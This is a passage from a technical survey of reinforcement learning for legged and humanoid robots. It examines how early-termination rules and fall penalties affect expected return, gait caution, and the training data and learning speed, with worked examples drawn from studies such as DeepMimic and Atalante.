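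On the scaled figures, a perfect walker loses about 8 when it falls, half from the explicit penalty and half from lost future reward. A beginner with only 0.4 of future reward to lose is down about 4.4, nearly all of it from the explicit penalty. The −200 therefore matters most early in training, when the implied penalty is weakest or even favours falling. It still applies after the robot has learned to walk, and then it discourages any movement that risks a fall.

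By the equivalence above, a penalty of 200 at γ = 0.99 ranks policies the same way as a survival bonus of 2 per step, which equals the most the H1 can earn per step from tracking. In the Walker2D experiment, the successful bonus was about two-thirds of the estimated reward from walking, and the bonus that led to standing still was more than three times as large. The H1 setting lies between them, but the comparison is rough because the bodies, rewards and algorithms differ.

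The bonus and the penalty rank policies identically, but they may not train them equally well. The policy receives the bonus on every step but encounters the penalty only when it fails. The critic also has to learn different values. With a bonus of 2, an H1 that tracks perfectly has a value of 400 and a fallen one has 0. With the penalty, the values are 200 before the fall and −200 on the step where it happens.

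Scaling rewards by step length weakens the effect of one-off events when the simulation takes more steps per second. According to mjlab, the scaling keeps the expected total for an episode the same at 50 or 200 steps per second, because four times as many steps each contribute a quarter as much. That works for tracking, which is rewarded on every step, but a fall happens on only one step, so at 200 steps per second a weight of −200 subtracts 1 instead of 4. If the programmer also raises γ to 0.9975 to keep the two-second horizon, perfect tracking is still worth 4, and the explicit penalty is only a quarter of that. The programmer would have to change the weight to −800 to preserve the balance.

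A second function in Isaac Lab lets the programmer penalise some failure conditions and not others, for example a fall but not a robot that leaves the map. It adds up the conditions that apply, so it penalises a robot twice for crossing both its tilt limit and its height limit on the same step, while the basic function penalises it once. Neither function distinguishes a hard crash from a slow sag one centimetre below the height limit, so a programmer who wants a softer landing has to reward it separately.

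### Freezing the robot where it fell

Another way to stop a fall from cancelling later penalties is to keep counting them. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) does this when comparing algorithms that train a policy under several constraints at once. Each constraint limits how often something undesirable happens, and the algorithm tracks it separately from the reward. The test robots include the two-legged Cassie and the four-legged Laikago. Both receive a penalty of 1 for every step in which the body tilts more than 15 degrees, and another for every step in which the centre of mass is below 0.7 m for Cassie or 0.35 m for Laikago. A third penalty applies when feet touch the ground at the wrong time.

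The reward in these walking tasks combines a penalty for missing the commanded velocity with a smaller term for power use. If falling ended the episode, a robot could avoid both the velocity penalty and the constraint costs by falling. Lim and Yoo instead run every episode for a fixed number of steps. When a robot falls, they hold its state and reward constant until the end so that termination doesn't distort the measured constraints.

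An example with made-up numbers shows the distortion. Suppose a robot may tilt more than 15 degrees on at most 5% of steps. Lim and Yoo convert rate limits like this into discounted totals by multiplying by 1/(1 − γ), which gives a limit of 5 at γ = 0.99. The robot walks upright for 90 steps, tips past 15 degrees, and falls on step 100. If the episode ends there, its discounted tilt cost is 3.9, which is within the limit. If it stays frozen in its tilted pose until step 500, the cost is about 40, eight times the limit. Under early termination, a robot that wobbled but stayed up could easily have a higher tilt cost than the one that fell.

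With frozen episodes, every policy's totals cover the same number of steps, so an algorithm can't look better by producing robots that fall sooner. Freezing also gives the fallen state a nonzero value. If the robot's reward on its last moving step is r and many steps remain, repeating that reward gives the state a value of about r/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a robot that falls while earning −1 per step gets a value of about −100, compared with 0 under early termination.

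That value depends heavily on when the code detects the fall. Suppose a robot commanded to walk at 1 m/s topples forward, and its body is moving at 1 m/s when the freeze begins. The velocity error is then zero, and the robot keeps a perfect tracking score for the rest of the episode while lying on the ground. In Lim and Yoo's tasks, the tilt and height costs would still count against it. If a programmer copied the freeze into an ordinary walking task without those costs, a robot that fell at the right moment could earn as much as one that walked well.

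## Caution in gait and balance

Because the robot receives no further reward after a fall, a slower or more braced gait can earn more in total than a faster one, even if it earns less at every time step. This can happen even when the training algorithm only maximises expected return, with no added penalty for risk.

### When a faster gait pays

Suppose a robot earns a reward of r on every step and has a probability p of falling on each one. With probability 1 − p it is still walking afterwards, and its prospects are the same as before:

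V = r + γ(1 − p)V, which gives V = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a safe gait that earns a reward of 1 per time step and never falls has a discounted return of 100. A fast gait that earns 1.2 per step gains 0.2 on each step, but a fall ends the episode and forfeits 0.99 × 100 = 99 in future reward. The fast gait therefore has the higher return only if it falls less than once every 99/0.2 = 495 steps on average, a probability p below 0.00202 per step. At 50 steps a second, that is one fall about every ten seconds.

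The limit moves with the cost of falling:

| Result of a fall | Reward lost | The fast gait pays if the robot falls less than once in |
|---|---|---|
| One second without reward, then walking resumes | 39 | 4 s |
| The episode ends | 99 | 10 s |
| The episode ends with a termination penalty of 100 | 199 | 20 s |

The top row describes a robot that can get up and resume walking within a second. Under early termination, the fast gait is worthwhile for that robot only if the robot stays up about two and a half times as long between falls. The rule adds nothing for a robot that can't get up.

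The discount factor matters as much as the penalty. Raising γ to 0.995 doubles the value of the safe gait and moves the limit from 10 to 20 seconds, just as the penalty of 100 does. At γ = 0.95 the limit drops to about two seconds.

In velocity-command walking, a robot gains nothing by going faster than the command, so caution would show up as walking too slowly. The main reward term in legged_gym is nearly flat close to the commanded speed. With a command of 1 m/s, a robot walking at 0.9 m/s still earns 0.96 per step, and one walking at 0.8 m/s earns 0.85. If slowing down prevents every fall, dropping to 0.9 m/s is worthwhile if the robot would otherwise fall more than once in 49 seconds, while dropping to 0.8 m/s is worthwhile only if it would fall more than once in 11 seconds.

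### Risk aversion in the strict sense

Risk aversion usually means accepting a lower average to get fewer very bad outcomes. The calculation above compares only averages, so it doesn't involve that tradeoff.

At the break-even rate of one fall in ten seconds, the fast gait has an average return of 100, but individual runs vary widely. A robot that falls after one second gets 47, and one that stays up for ten seconds gets 119. The safe gait returns 100 every time, so the two gaits are equal when training on expected return. A risk-averse objective would favor the safe gait.

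A common objective of this kind is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen share of the worst runs. In the worst quarter of the fast gait's runs, the robot falls within about three seconds, and the average return is 54. For the fast gait to match the safe gait on this measure, the robot would have to fall less than once in about 45 seconds.

Computing a risk measure requires more information than the average return. The critic in distributional reinforcement learning provides it by predicting a range of possible returns. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) describes its method as the first to use such a critic for risk-sensitive walking. The method also uses the spread of the predicted returns as a sign of danger and switches policies accordingly.

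Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single ANYmal policy with an adjustable risk preference. Their critic predicts a set of equally likely returns for each state. A risk-averse setting gives extra weight to the low returns, while a risk-seeking setting gives it to the high ones, and PPO uses the weighted average in place of the ordinary value. The policy receives the setting as an input, so an operator can change it while the robot walks.

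On a simulated obstacle course, the risk-averse robot walked slowly and got down a staircase with 25 cm steps on every attempt. It would not climb a 55 cm barrier or step into an 85 cm pit. The risk-seeking robot walked faster and usually got over the barrier, but fell on most attempts at the stairs.

They then commanded the real robot to walk up two steps at 1.2 m/s. These counts follow from the percentages in their results:

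| Setting | 27 cm step (8 tries) | 41 cm step (7 tries) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2 refusals, 4 failures, 2 successes | 6 refusals, 1 failure |
| Neutral | 1 refusal, 6 failures, 1 success | 7 failures |
| Risk-seeking | 3 failures, 5 successes | 7 failures |

The paper's text lists eight tries at the higher step and seven at the lower, which doesn't match the percentages. Its formula and its results also use opposite signs for the risk-averse setting. With so few tries, only the large differences mean much, especially the six refusals at the 41 cm step.

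The neutral setting maximises expected return. Schneider and colleagues trained the neutral policy in legged_gym with early termination and a reward for staying alive, yet the robot attempted the 41 cm step every time and never climbed it. So those two incentives together did not produce the refusals that the risk-averse setting did. The neutral policy's estimate of its chances may still have been accurate in simulation, where the risk-seeking robot could climb higher obstacles.

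In a separate simulated comparison, more risk-averse settings generally gave a higher average return. This is surprising because risk-neutral training optimizes average return directly. One possible reason is that the evaluation did not discount rewards, so surviving to the end of the episode counted for more than it had in training. Schneider and colleagues suggest that risk-seeking policies kept attempting high-reward actions that often failed. They trained each method only once for this comparison, so the result could also be partly due to chance.

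In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) maximized expected return while requiring the average return of the worst runs to stay above a moving threshold. They trained several policies with different definitions of "worst" for the Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot. They argue that a strongly risk-averse policy suits rocky ground but is too slow or conservative on flat ground, so their system tries the policies after deployment and settles on the one with the best returns, which took under two minutes. They report nearly twice the average and worst-case performance of ordinary PPO in unfamiliar conditions, which suggests that ordinary training can leave a robot not cautious enough when conditions change.

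### The Atalante exoskeleton

*Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues, 2022) makes the most explicit claim that early termination causes caution. They worked on Atalante, a crutch-free motorised exoskeleton for people with disabilities. The simulation treats the wearer and exoskeleton as one humanoid with their combined mass. The policy has to keep this humanoid standing while the simulator pushes its pelvis about every three seconds, each time for 0.4 seconds with a peak force of 800 newtons.

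An episode lasts up to 60 seconds. It ends early under any of six rules:

- **Pelvis:** it sinks below 0.3 m, tilts more than 23 degrees sideways, or pitches outside a range of −14 to 40 degrees.
- **Feet:** the two footprints come within 2 cm of each other.
- **Joint stops:** a joint hits its mechanical limit at 0.6 rad/s or faster.
- **Drift:** within 20 seconds, the robot moves more than 2 m along one horizontal axis or 3 m along the other, or turns more than 90 degrees.
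- **Return to standing:** the joints haven't come close to the standing pose at any moment in the past four seconds.
- **Power:** the motors' mechanical power reaches 3 kW.

Several of these rules protect the wearer or the hardware and have little to do with falling. The pelvis rule, for instance, is partly meant to avoid frightening the wearer and people nearby.

Duburcq and colleagues argue that termination makes the policy risk-averse. Every reward in their task is positive, so ending an episode early limits the return to a fraction of its maximum. Because the pushes are random, the robot needs a margin of safety to avoid this reliably. They add that the argument depends on positive rewards, since otherwise the policy would learn to end episodes early. Their algorithm is PPO with an ordinary critic, so the caution they describe is the kind in the break-even calculation, not a preference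 for less variable returns.

The return-to-standing rule exists because of this caution. When another push may come within seconds, a robot can stay crouched or braced all the time. It loses some reward for being out of position but is less likely to lose all later reward through termination. Duburcq and colleagues report that rewarding the standing pose was not effective, because robustness still brought more reward. Their rule allows any posture during a recovery but requires the robot to return to standing within four seconds. The combined joint error has to drop below 0.3, which allows one joint to be 17 degrees off or all twelve to be 5 degrees off. A permanent crouch would fail this test, so termination now discourages constant bracing as well as encouraging it.

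The same trade-off appears elsewhere in their design. Without a reward for foot placement, the policy learned to stand with its legs spread, which they call unnatural and suboptimal. They also found that rewarding smooth movement was unreliable because the policy would ignore any reward term that made falls more likely, so they put the smoothness requirement directly into PPO's training objective.

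The paper gives no measurements of posture with and without the return-to-standing rule. Its ablation, which removes parts of the method to test what each contributes, removes the safety rules as a group. Without them, training levelled off after about 30 million steps, compared with about 100 million for the full method. This conflicts with the paper's statement that well-chosen termination rules make learning faster. The paper calls the policy trained without these rules too dangerous for the real device. The published curves show reward and episode length, so they can't be used to determine whether the rules made the robot stand lower or take shorter steps.

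Another part of the ablation replaced the reward function with a constant 1 per step. For the first 25 million steps, the robot learned about as well as it had with the original reward, and it finished only slightly behind. A policy can increase a constant reward only by delaying termination, so the six rules supplied nearly all the information about how to behave.

Duburcq and colleagues also compare their robot, Atalante, with an earlier simulated result on Valkyrie, a humanoid of about the same weight. Atalante withstood pushes of about 190 newton-seconds, enough to change the speed of a 135 kg body by 1.4 m/s, and Valkyrie withstood 240. The researchers attribute the gap partly to their safety rules, but Atalante's torque limits are also about 50% lower. The controllers differ too, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the rules.

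When pushed hard from the front or back in simulation, the robot stepped to recover and sometimes jumped, so its trained response was not timid either. The policy also worked on the real exoskeleton with several wearers, although those tests were qualitative.

### A late change of gait on a real robot

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained a four-legged Unitree A1 robot to walk from scratch on real ground in about 20 minutes. An episode ended only when the robot rolled or pitched more than 30 degrees, and a separate policy then stood it back up. On flat ground, the robot could inch forward after five minutes. After 10 minutes it took fairly large steps but couldn't keep its balance. After 15 it adopted what the paper calls "more conservative behavior" and walked without falling.

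This change seems to follow from the break-even calculation, but Smith and colleagues don't connect it to resets. They say only that the robot moved this way to walk and stay balanced at the same time. They tested several design choices in simulation, including the range of joint motion and the controller's damping, but not the termination rule.

The reward function may also explain the caution. Reward is highest anywhere from the target speed to twice that speed, so a robot moving faster than the target could slow down to it without losing anything. Standing still earns half the maximum. A robot also misses out on walking reward while it is on the ground, whether or not the episode ends. The critic's target, as printed, adds future reward after every step, even when the episode terminates. If the code follows that formula, ending an episode doesn't remove any predicted reward, and the caution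 must have come from something else.

### Agile robots trained under strict rules

Strict termination rules and acrobatic movement often go together, so early termination does not simply make robots timid. The DeepMimic characters learned backflips under a rule that ended each episode when they fell, and recent humanoid projects combine demanding terrain with even stricter limits.

*TAGA* (2026), which trains agile humanoid walking, ends an episode when any part of the body other than the feet touches the environment with more than 1 newton of force. It also ends the episode if the robot lands so hard that its hip accelerates at more than 225 m/s² (about 23 g). This second limit discourages stiff landings but still lets the robot leave the ground. *BeamDojo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) taught a Unitree G1 to cross stepping stones and narrow beams. In the last stage of training, a single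 misstep ended the episode. The real robot succeeded in 80% of its trials on such terrain.

A reward for following commands can explain this combination. Suppose a robot commanded to move at 1 m/s reaches a gap with clear ground beyond it. With legged_gym's two tracking terms, walking on yields a reward of 1.5 per step, or 150 in total. Standing at the edge yields 0.52 per step, mostly for facing the right way, or 52 in total. If a failed jump ends the episode and returns 0, jumping has a higher expected return than standing still when it succeeds in more than 52/150, or 35%, of attempts. A termination penalty of 100 raises that threshold to 61%.

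The early-termination rule can favour reckless attempts when the safe alternative earns little reward. Caution is the better choice only if it still earns most of the reward, as walking at 0.9 m/s does or as standing in a crouch did for Atalante.

Designers of parkour policies adjust this balance directly. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes its policy's two objectives as following the velocity command and avoiding termination. It adds a bonus for any forward speed within a band around the command, so the robot can slow down to climb or vault without losing it. An observer could mistake this permitted slowdown for caution about a reset.

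### Other causes of a cautious gait

The termination rule determines how much reward the robot loses when it falls, while pushes, sensor noise and random variations in the simulated robot determine how often it falls. Whether a cautious gait is better depends on both. Suppose a robot using the fast gait from the first example falls once a minute when undisturbed, and a third of all pushes knock it over. With a push every ten seconds, as in legged_gym, it falls about once every 20 seconds, and the fast gait is worth using. With the same termination rule but a push every three seconds, roughly as for Atalante, it falls about once every eight seconds, and the safe gait is better.

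PPO's exploration also encourages caution. It adds random variation to the policy's actions during training, so a robot whose gait has little margin for error falls more often than it would without that variation. Duburcq and colleagues mention another cause, domain randomization, which varies properties such as mass and friction between simulated robots. They write that it helped the two-legged robot Cassie cope with disturbances but made its behaviour more conservative than necessary.

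Changing the reward can also make a policy more or less cautious while the termination rule stays the same. Schneider and colleagues trained an ordinary PPO policy that let an operator scale the reward for tracking the commanded velocity from zero to twice its normal weight. At low weights the robot fell less but followed commands less closely, and at zero it stopped walking. In *Gait in Eight* (2025), a four-legged robot learned to walk on real hardware, and additional penalties on its movement halved its falls during training at the same target velocity, so fewer falls don't always require a slower gait. Penalties can matter even more for acrobatics. In *Acrobotics* (2025), a four-legged parkour policy depended heavily on penalties for high torque and abrupt changes of action.

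Rewards can substantially alter a humanoid's posture on steep slopes. In *Physics-Guided Biomechanical Gait Adaptation for Humanoid Locomotion on Extreme Sloped Terrains* (2026), the first stage of training produced a robot that completed every run on a 20-degree slope but crouched low and moved slowly. After a second stage that added posture and gait rewards suited to the slope and gave the critic extra information, the robot walked faster and more upright. A second stage without those additions failed completely, so longer training alone doesn't explain the improvement. The experiment didn't test the effect of the termination rule.

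The evidence doesn't always show what made a robot's movement cautious. *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (Soenessardien, Przystupa and Luck, 2026) trained a simulated Booster K1 humanoid to stand with one foot on a rolling board and push with the other. Nine failure conditions restrict how it can do this. For instance, the foot on the board may not slide more than 5 cm, and the trunk may not drop below 0.4 m. The robot learned to push itself along, but the pushing foot barely left the ground.

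Soenessardien and colleagues partly attribute that foot's low height to a reward term that penalizes lifting it. They calculate that holding the foot 10 cm up reduces the reward by 0.018 per timestep. They didn't test this explanation by removing the term, and the termination rules could have had an effect of similar size. Their robots earned an average reward of 313 over 499 timesteps, so at γ = 0.99 ending an episode early would lose them roughly 50 in discounted reward. If lifting the foot higher caused one extra failure per minute, the lost reward would discourage high steps about as strongly as the penalty does.

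One of the nine termination conditions also affects speed. An episode ends when the board goes more than 1.4 m out, so a robot that skates well can end it by travelling far enough. The fastest of three training runs averaged 0.36 m/s and triggered this condition more than twice as often as the slowest, which averaged 0.19 m/s. The slowest robot received less reward per step than the fastest (0.60 against 0.64) but more per episode (352 against 306), because its episodes lasted longer. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, both gaits have a discounted return of about 52, so the training objective favored neither much. All three runs used the same rules, and the differences between them may be due to chance.

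### Experiments that come close to isolating the rule

A search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that changed only the termination rule or penalty and measured speed, step length or posture. Such a test would keep the rewards, pushes and noise the same and record how the robot walks under a fixed command.

Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026), in *AGILE*, changed how a failure counts. At the end of an episode, their method first adds back the critic's estimate of future reward, as code normally does only for a time-out. It then subtracts a fixed 5 from the reward if the robot has failed. The method rescales rewards beforehand, so the same 5 can serve for every task. If a state always leads to failure, its own value appears in its target, so repeated updates can lower that value by far more than 5, up to 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500. Zhao and colleagues compared this method with tuned termination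 penalties on a stand-up task. They measured the share of episodes that reached the time limit, which is a poor indication of how cautiously the robot moved.

The comparison of tracking limits for a muscle-driven character, also from 2026, changed only the termination threshold, but it mainly measured how many motions the character completed. The character had trouble with fast turns under the tightest limit. This could be due to caution, or the episodes may have ended too early for it to get enough practice at turning.

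The clearest effect on gait is still the 2020 Walker2D result, in which a large survival bonus left the character balancing on the spot.

Removing a posture limit can also reveal movements that the limit had excluded. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Batra and colleagues removed the minimum height from a simulated humanoid task. One resulting humanoid moved without using its feet. Their algorithm was searching for as many different patterns of foot contact as possible, including none, so the result doesn't show that a policy trained only to maximise its return would have stopped walking upright.

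## Learning speed and the data the rule keeps

Early termination also determines which situations the policy practises, even when the rule leaves the return unchanged. If the code resets a robot as soon as it falls, the next sample comes from a starting state. Without the reset, the simulator keeps recording the robot on the ground.

### What fills a batch

Suppose an untrained two-legged robot falls after 0.5 seconds and can't get up. A 20-second episode at 50 steps a second gives 1,000 samples. The robot is standing or falling in 25 of them and lying on the ground in the other 975. With early termination, the same 1,000 samples contain 40 attempts to stay up.

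legged_gym uses batches of 98,304 samples. If the resets are spread evenly over time, only about 2,460 samples in each batch would come from before a fall. If all the robots start together, the first batch would cover almost the whole fall, and roughly the next 40 batches would contain only robots on the ground.

The share of data collected on the ground shrinks as the policy improves. In a 20-second episode without early termination, a robot that falls after 5 seconds spends 75% of the episode on the ground, and one that falls after 15 seconds spends 25%. Once the robot stops falling, the rule no longer affects the data.

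Peng and colleagues compare this to class imbalance, where a classifier sees far more examples of one category than of others. They argue that without early termination, the network would use much of its capacity on states in which the character struggles in vain on the ground. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) trains simulated animals such as rats and fruit flies to copy recorded movements. It uses termination rules for the same reason, to avoid collecting data in states from which the animal can't recover.

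An experiment on batch size gives some idea of how much the lost samples might matter. In *Learning to Walk With Less*, Affonso, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 on flat ground for 500 policy updates, varying the number of robots and steps per batch. The peak reward, averaged over three runs, was 36.8 with 98,304 samples per batch and 5.5 with 6,144. The 2,460 useful samples in the example would make an even smaller batch. The comparison is loose, because the Go1 experiment used smaller batches rather than batches full of fallen robots. Samples from fallen robots could hurt learning by fitting the networks to states that don't matter, or help it by teaching the critic that falling is bad.

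A programmer could change the data without changing the reward, or the reverse. If the code resets a fallen robot but treats the fall as a time-out, the critic's estimate replaces the missing future reward. The reset then keeps ground samples out of the batch without reducing the robot's future reward. However, the critic never receives data from robots on the ground, so its estimate of a fallen state's value is a guess. Alternatively, the code could leave the robot on the ground for the rest of the episode with a reward of zero. The return would be the same as under early termination, but the batch would fill up with ground samples.

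### Flips with and without early termination

Peng and colleagues ran the best-known test of early termination in 2018. Their normal training ends an episode when the character's torso or head touches the ground. For comparison, they trained some policies without this rule, so every episode ran for the full 20 seconds, and others without reference state initialization (RSI), so every episode started from the same state.

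They then tested all the policies from a fixed starting state with termination switched off. A character that fell during the test stayed down and kept collecting any imitation reward it could earn there. The scores are average returns, scaled so that 0 is the lowest possible return and 1 the highest:

| Motion | RSI and early termination | RSI only | Early termination only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 | 0.730 |
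| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 | 0.717 |
| Spinkick | 0.848 | 0.358 | 0.858 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 | 0.981 |

Without early termination, the score fell by more than half on all three acrobatic motions and hardly changed for walking. Most of the figures come from one training run each, although Peng and colleagues report that the behaviours were consistent across several runs. Chance is unlikely to explain three drops that large, but it could easily explain the differences in the walking row.

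The low scores reflect a local optimum, a solution that small changes to the policy can't improve although a much better one exists. Without early termination, the character could fall over and mime the motion while lying on the ground. This earns reward because the pose and velocity terms, as printed, compare the rotations and speeds of the joints, which a character can partly match in any position. Together these terms make up 0.75 of the maximum reward. The terms for the hands, feet and centre of mass use positions in the world, so a character on the ground loses most of the remaining 0.25. Its limbs also press against the floor, which may be why the measured scores are only about half of 0.75.

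A rough calculation shows how hard it is to leave this optimum. Peng and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.95, so a constant reward of 0.38 per step has a value of 0.38/0.05 = 7.6. Suppose a beginner receives 0.5 per step while upright, for a value of 10 if it stays up. Falling and miming lowers that value by 2.4 without early termination, whereas a fall with early termination removes the full 10, about four times as much.

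Besides affecting reward, early termination changes the training data. The policy acts 30 times a second and each batch contains 4,096 samples, so a batch covers about seven full 20-second episodes. If the character falls after half a second and resets at once, the batch covers about 270 attempts. With RSI, each attempt starts at a different point in the motion, so early termination gives the policy many more chances to practise the middle and end of a flip.

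The experiment removed both effects at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. The walking result suggests that ground samples alone don't prevent learning. An untrained walker presumably also fell early and spent most of each 20-second episode on the ground, yet the final policy scored 0.974. The flips may have failed because training is more likely to end in miming when the motion is difficult, or because a difficult motion takes more attempts to learn.

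The scores for training without RSI also need careful interpretation. The backflip policy scored 0.730, close to the full method's 0.791, but the character never learned to flip and instead made a small backwards hop and stayed upright. It could match the reference before take-off and after landing, and lost reward mainly while the reference was turning in the air. In a separate evaluation that used random starting points and early termination, Peng and colleagues' fully trained backflip policy scored 0.729, almost the same as the hop had scored in the other test. Because such different motions can receive similar scores, they looked at the motions as well as the returns when judging RSI.

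### Early termination as a constraint

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, gave a mathematical account of why early termination can speed up learning. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard description of a reinforcement learning task in terms of states, actions, rewards and the rules that lead from one state to the next. A constrained MDP adds a cost for undesirable events and a limit on their total. The policy should maximise

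r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H, subject to c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H ≤ C

on average, where H is the number of steps in an episode, c is the cost on each step and C is the limit. If a fall costs 1 and C is 0, the robot may never fall.

Sun and colleagues convert the constrained task into one without a separate constraint, which they call an early-terminated MDP. When the total cost so far exceeds C, the episode moves to an artificial end state and the policy receives a final reward rₑ. They prove that if rₑ is low enough, the best policy for this task is also best for the constrained one. The policy might do best by falling on purpose if rₑ is too high.

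Their argument about speed counts states. For a simplified task with a finite list of states and no randomness, they use an earlier result on regret, the total reward that a learner misses while it is still finding the best policy. In the worst case, regret for the best possible algorithm is proportional to the number of states. Early termination removes the forbidden states from the list and adds one end state, so the worst-case regret without it is larger by a factor of at least

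S / (S − F + 1)

where S is the number of states and F is the number that are forbidden. If a task has 10,000 states and 9,000 of them are falls, the factor is about 10. Shorter episodes can save further samples.

This formula doesn't predict the speed-up for a real training run, because a robot's joint angles and velocities vary continuously and a neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. The proof also assumes that a robot can never leave a forbidden state after entering it. That assumption fits a fallen robot that can't get up, but not one that has to learn to get up.

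Sun and colleagues call a constraint loose if the best policy would satisfy it anyway, and tight if it changes the best policy. A minimum height for a robot rewarded for running forward is usually loose, because falling slows the robot down. The same limit becomes tight if the best movement includes a crawl or a roll. A ban on crossing lava is tight if the lava lies on the robot's shortest route to its goal, because the robot has to take another route. A loose constraint can speed up learning without ruling out a better solution.

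One study tested loose constraints on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, three simulated bodies rewarded for moving forward. It used TD3 with and without a recurrent network that summarises the last few steps. Both versions learned to move on all three bodies with early termination, but neither succeeded on any of them without it.

The survival bonus complicated this comparison. Without early termination, every episode runs to the end and collects the same total bonus, 1,000 for Hopper and Walker and 5,000 for Humanoid. Sun and colleagues removed the bonus from training to compare the two conditions fairly, then restored it for evaluation to keep their scores comparable with earlier work. If the evaluation also ended episodes at a fall, a policy that had learned to move along the ground would have scored almost nothing, even if it had earned some reward in training.

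These runs also changed the reward and the data together. Without the bonus, the explicit penalty for ending an episode was only 1, which at γ = 0.99 has the same effect as a survival bonus of 0.01 per step. The printed algorithm also adds predicted future reward after every step, including the last. If the code did the same, the total penalty for a fall was little more than that 1, and most of the benefit must have come from the data. However, the printed version may just omit the step that sets the future reward to zero.

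Early termination doesn't guarantee that a walker will learn, even with the same algorithm. Reda and colleagues trained a Walker2D without a survival bonus, and it only fell forward. The extra penalties in their reward may have made walking harder to discover.

### What the policy never sees

Removing the ground samples also removes information. Sun and colleagues show this with a simple maze in which stepping into lava ends the episode. A randomly moving agent that starts in the centre reaches much less of the maze than it would if the lava were harmless. They call this limited state visitation and consider it the main difficulty of learning with early termination.

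Their recurrent network is meant to help the policy generalise to states it hasn't seen. In mazes with lava, it reached the goal in 10 of 10 runs on an easy layout and 8 of 10 on a hard one, while ordinary TD3 managed 2 of 10 on each. The advantage was much larger when every episode started in the centre than when episodes started all over the maze. However, the recurrent version also did better on 13 of 16 general benchmark tasks, so it may simply be a stronger algorithm.

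Varied starting states, such as those RSI provides, address the same problem more directly, but they have to suit the task. If the first few actions always end in failure, the code resets the robot repeatedly, and each attempt contains too little useful experience.

*HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trains Atlas and G1 humanoids to follow velocity commands with a humanlike gait. A robot that is standing when it receives a command to sprint has to accelerate violently, which can end the episode before it learns anything. *HuMBLE* therefore starts the robot from a moment in the human motion data with a velocity close to the commanded one, with a small random change to the pose.

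Zhang and colleagues also use a time limit to select data. In part of the training, the policy must reproduce a human motion without seeing the full reference, so small errors build up until the robot has drifted too far for the imitation reward to be informative. They keep these episodes short, which removes the later, less useful samples much as a strict tracking limit would, but without counting the drift as a failure. They don't report experiments that isolate the effect of the starting states or the episode length.

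The way the policy controls the joints can also spoil a good starting state. Weng and colleagues describe a humanoid that starts an episode kneeling. An untrained policy with ordinary joint targets tends to choose angles near the standing pose, so the robot pops up and immediately loses its balance, and resetting it only leads to another failure. They had the policy output corrections to the reference joint angles instead, so even an untrained policy starts close to a kneeling pose. They report much faster learning, especially for motions far from a normal stand.

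Some starting states are impossible to recover from because of the surroundings. *Deep Whole-body Parkour* (2026) randomises where a robot starts relative to the obstacles and adds a test for robots that are stuck. Without this test, a large share of the training steps were useless. The policy trained without it still completed the whole motion, but with slightly larger errors in body position.

### Bodies that rarely fall

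A fall rule helps little when a robot seldom falls. Heess and colleagues described no such rule for the snake and quadruped they trained in 2016, and in DeepMimic, the walking policy reached almost the same return with or without early termination.

More recent evidence from four-legged robots is indirect. To save simulation time, Affonso and colleagues trained a network to predict the next state and reward, then used its predictions for the last few steps of each batch. The network can't predict terminations, so if a simulated robot would have crashed during those steps, the predicted episode continues.

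On the Go1, Affonso and colleagues replaced up to 4 of every 16 simulated steps with predicted ones. Peak reward averaged 33.35, compared with 33.27 for ordinary PPO with 16 simulated steps, and training reached a set reward threshold after 19.6 million simulated steps instead of 27.5 million. The missing terminations evidently did little harm. They warn that predicted steps could become physically invalid in tasks with frequent early termination, and they limit their claims to flat ground.

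The timing of the predicted steps also mattered. The successful version increased their number gradually from zero over the first 100 updates. When the researchers used four predicted steps from the start, the average reward was only 9.17, which they attribute to inaccurate predictions early in training. An untrained robot also falls most often at that stage, so the missing terminations may have contributed. The experiment kept termination in the simulated steps, so it doesn't show how a quadruped would learn with no fall rule.

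### Rules that discard useful attempts

A stricter rule removes more bad samples, but past a certain point it removes good ones too. Sun and colleagues give an example in which an agent starts inside a ring of forbidden ground and is allowed to cross it once. If the code ends the episode at the first contact, the agent never learns what to do on the other side. A humanoid that has to put a hand on the floor to recover from a stumble would face the same problem if any hand contact ended the episode.

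*TaskNPoint* (2026), which teaches humanoids skills such as a tennis backhand from a reference motion, avoids this by limiting errors in only one direction. An episode ends if any tracked body part sinks more than 0.25 m below its reference height. Horizontal errors don't end it, because the robot has to move away from the reference to reach a ball in a different place. The trained policy tracked tennis targets reliably up to about 0.6 m from the original one. A horizontal limit of 0.25 m could have ended many of those attempts while the robot was correctly moving toward the ball. Beyond 0.6 m, training became less stable, as the policy took longer to find the reward for hitting the target.

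Strict limits can help early in training but hurt later, as Li and colleagues found with tracking limits for their muscle-driven character. A tight limit initially stops many hopeless attempts, but once the policy can recover from larger errors, the limit prevents it from practising those recoveries. Atalante's safety rules also slowed its training.

*Stubborn* (2026) tests early termination more directly, in humanoid motion tracking. Its training method ends an episode with a set probability when the robot violates a limit, and the paper compares several probabilities while keeping the other training settings unchanged. Tracking errors were larger early in training when violations never ended an episode (a probability of zero). This agrees with the older results on learning speed, although here too the rule changed both the reward and the data.

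Discarding samples collected on the ground shortens training, but it also removes data the robot needs if it must learn to get up after a fall. In *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026), a policy that learned both recovery and tracking took about 16,000 updates to converge, compared with about 2,500 for tracking alone, but reached a comparable tracking error.

### Algorithms that reuse old data

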